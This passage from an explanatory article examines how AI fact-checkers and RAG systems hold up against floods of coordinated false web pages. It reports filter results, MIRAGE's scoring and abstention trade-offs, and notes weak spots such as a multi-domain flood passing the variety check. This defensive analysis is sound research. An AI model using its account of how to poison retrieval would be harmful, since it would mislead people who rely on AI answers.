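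| Checker and false evidence | Verdicts reversed, without and with the filter | All wrong verdicts, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| DEFAME, uniform | 33.5% to 10.0% | 47.6% to 35.3% |
| DEFAME, varied | 42.4% to 26.0% | 55.8% to 47.2% |
| InFact, uniform | 35.8% to 13.9% | 53.6% to 29.6% |
| InFact, varied | 46.0% to 26.6% | 65.3% to 47.5% |

The filter prevented well over half of the reversals when the false evidence was uniform, but only about 40% when it was varied. Even in DEFAME's best case, 35% of its verdicts were still wrong, mostly because it answered "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" on claims it had previously got right. Rewording the claim before the search barely changed the number of reversals for uniform evidence. A filter for unnatural writing would have failed, because the false evidence read as naturally as the other evidence.

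Discarding similar passages would work well against the seven near-copies about Dunmere, since only the visiting hours would be left. But if the hospital really had closed, several newspapers might print the same agency report, and the filter would discard that too. Keeping one passage from each group would be safer, because it would remove the apparent agreement but keep the report.

### Checking each statement in a long answer

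A long answer may contain dozens of statements, some supported by good pages and others by false ones. *MIRAGE* checks them before the model writes anything. It splits twenty retrieved passages into sentences and uses a small language model to judge whether sentences from different passages support or contradict each other. It also searches for evidence against the most important ones. Each sentence then receives the score

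$$s=\log(1+\text{supporting sentences})+\alpha\cdot\text{site quality}+\beta\cdot\text{relevance}$$

where *α* and *β* set how much the last two terms matter. The program removes sentences that conflict with the rest, then decides whether to trust what remains. If there are few contradictions and the sentences come from enough different web domains, the model writes its answer from them. Otherwise it ignores the search results and answers from memory.

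The table shows factuality scores out of 100 for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Retrieved pages | Ordinary RAG | *MIRAGE* |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half polluted | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All polluted | 39.9 | 78.0 |

The model scored 75.9 without retrieval, so almost all of the improvement with fully polluted pages came from ignoring them. The result with half the pages polluted is more impressive, because the system also used the clean ones. RobustRAG did poorly in the same test, as the loss of its guarantee would suggest. With GPT-4o-mini and fully polluted pages, it scored lower than ordinary RAG on all four question sets, although it helped a smaller model.

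These tests suit *MIRAGE* better than a flood would. The researchers corrupted each page separately, so the errors usually contradicted one another, whereas the Dunmere pages all contain the same error. If eighteen of twenty passages reported the closure, each report could have seventeen others supporting it, and the first term of its score would be 2.9 (using natural logarithms). An unsupported sentence about visiting hours would get zero. The false pages also come from different domains, so they would pass the check for variety. When all the pages were polluted, that check mattered more than any other single component, and removing it lowered the score by 26.5%. It is also the component that a flood across many cheap web addresses can satisfy most easily.

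The paper acknowledges that coordinated misinformation may look trustworthy to the system. Even if the system rejected the Dunmere pages, answering from memory wouldn't help, because the story is too recent.

### Declining to answer

A checker that can't tell whether eight pages are independent could abstain. How sure it should be before giving a verdict depends on the harm of a mistake. If a wrong verdict does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, and no verdict does neither, the checker should answer only when its probability of being right is above

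$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

If a wrong verdict is four times as harmful as a right one is useful, this threshold is 80%. When the checker recognised all the copies, the probability that the Dunmere hospital closed was 59%, so the checker should abstain. But a checker that counted the seven false pages separately would be almost certain of the closure and would not abstain. Abstention therefore works only if the checker has already discounted the copies.

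Caution also leaves many true claims unanswered. *MIRAGE* rejected 12.8% of clean sets of search results. Suppose a checker with the same rejection rate handled 1,000 claims, 20 of them targeted by flooding. It would decline to answer about 125 of the 980 claims with sound evidence. Even if it caught all 20 flooded claims, it would lose about six good answers for each bad one it prevented. This may be worthwhile for medical emergencies, but probably not for sports results.

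Abstention might satisfy operators who only want to create doubt. Someone who floods the web with false reports that an open hospital has closed can stop a cautious checker from confirming that it is open. People could review the claims that the software declines, but Wei and colleagues list auditable human review as an unsolved problem. A flood could also fill the reviewers' queue, as planted tips fill fact-checkers' queues.

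### Tracing a claim to its first source

The checker would respond better to the Dunmere pages by finding out where the story began. It would put the pages in order of publication, follow any links or credits, and compare the pages' wording to look for the earliest version. It could then judge one source instead of forty-five. This kind of search traced the supposed Sean Connery letter to a satirical website.

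Tracing a story to its earliest version takes extra searches and reading. Following one link from each of eight pages would double the number of pages the checker reads, and the earliest version may not be among the search results. Publishers can also manipulate dates, so Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on them. In Dunmere the trail would probably end at a new website that credits "local sources", which is a good reason to distrust the story but doesn't prove it false.

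Some true stories also begin with a source that nobody outside the newsroom can check. If the hospital really were about to close, a nurse might tell the local newspaper before the official announcement and ask it not to print her name. Software cannot distinguish her from the nurse that a content farm invented. A checker that required a verifiable first source would leave the newspaper's accurate report unconfirmed until the hospital announced the closure.
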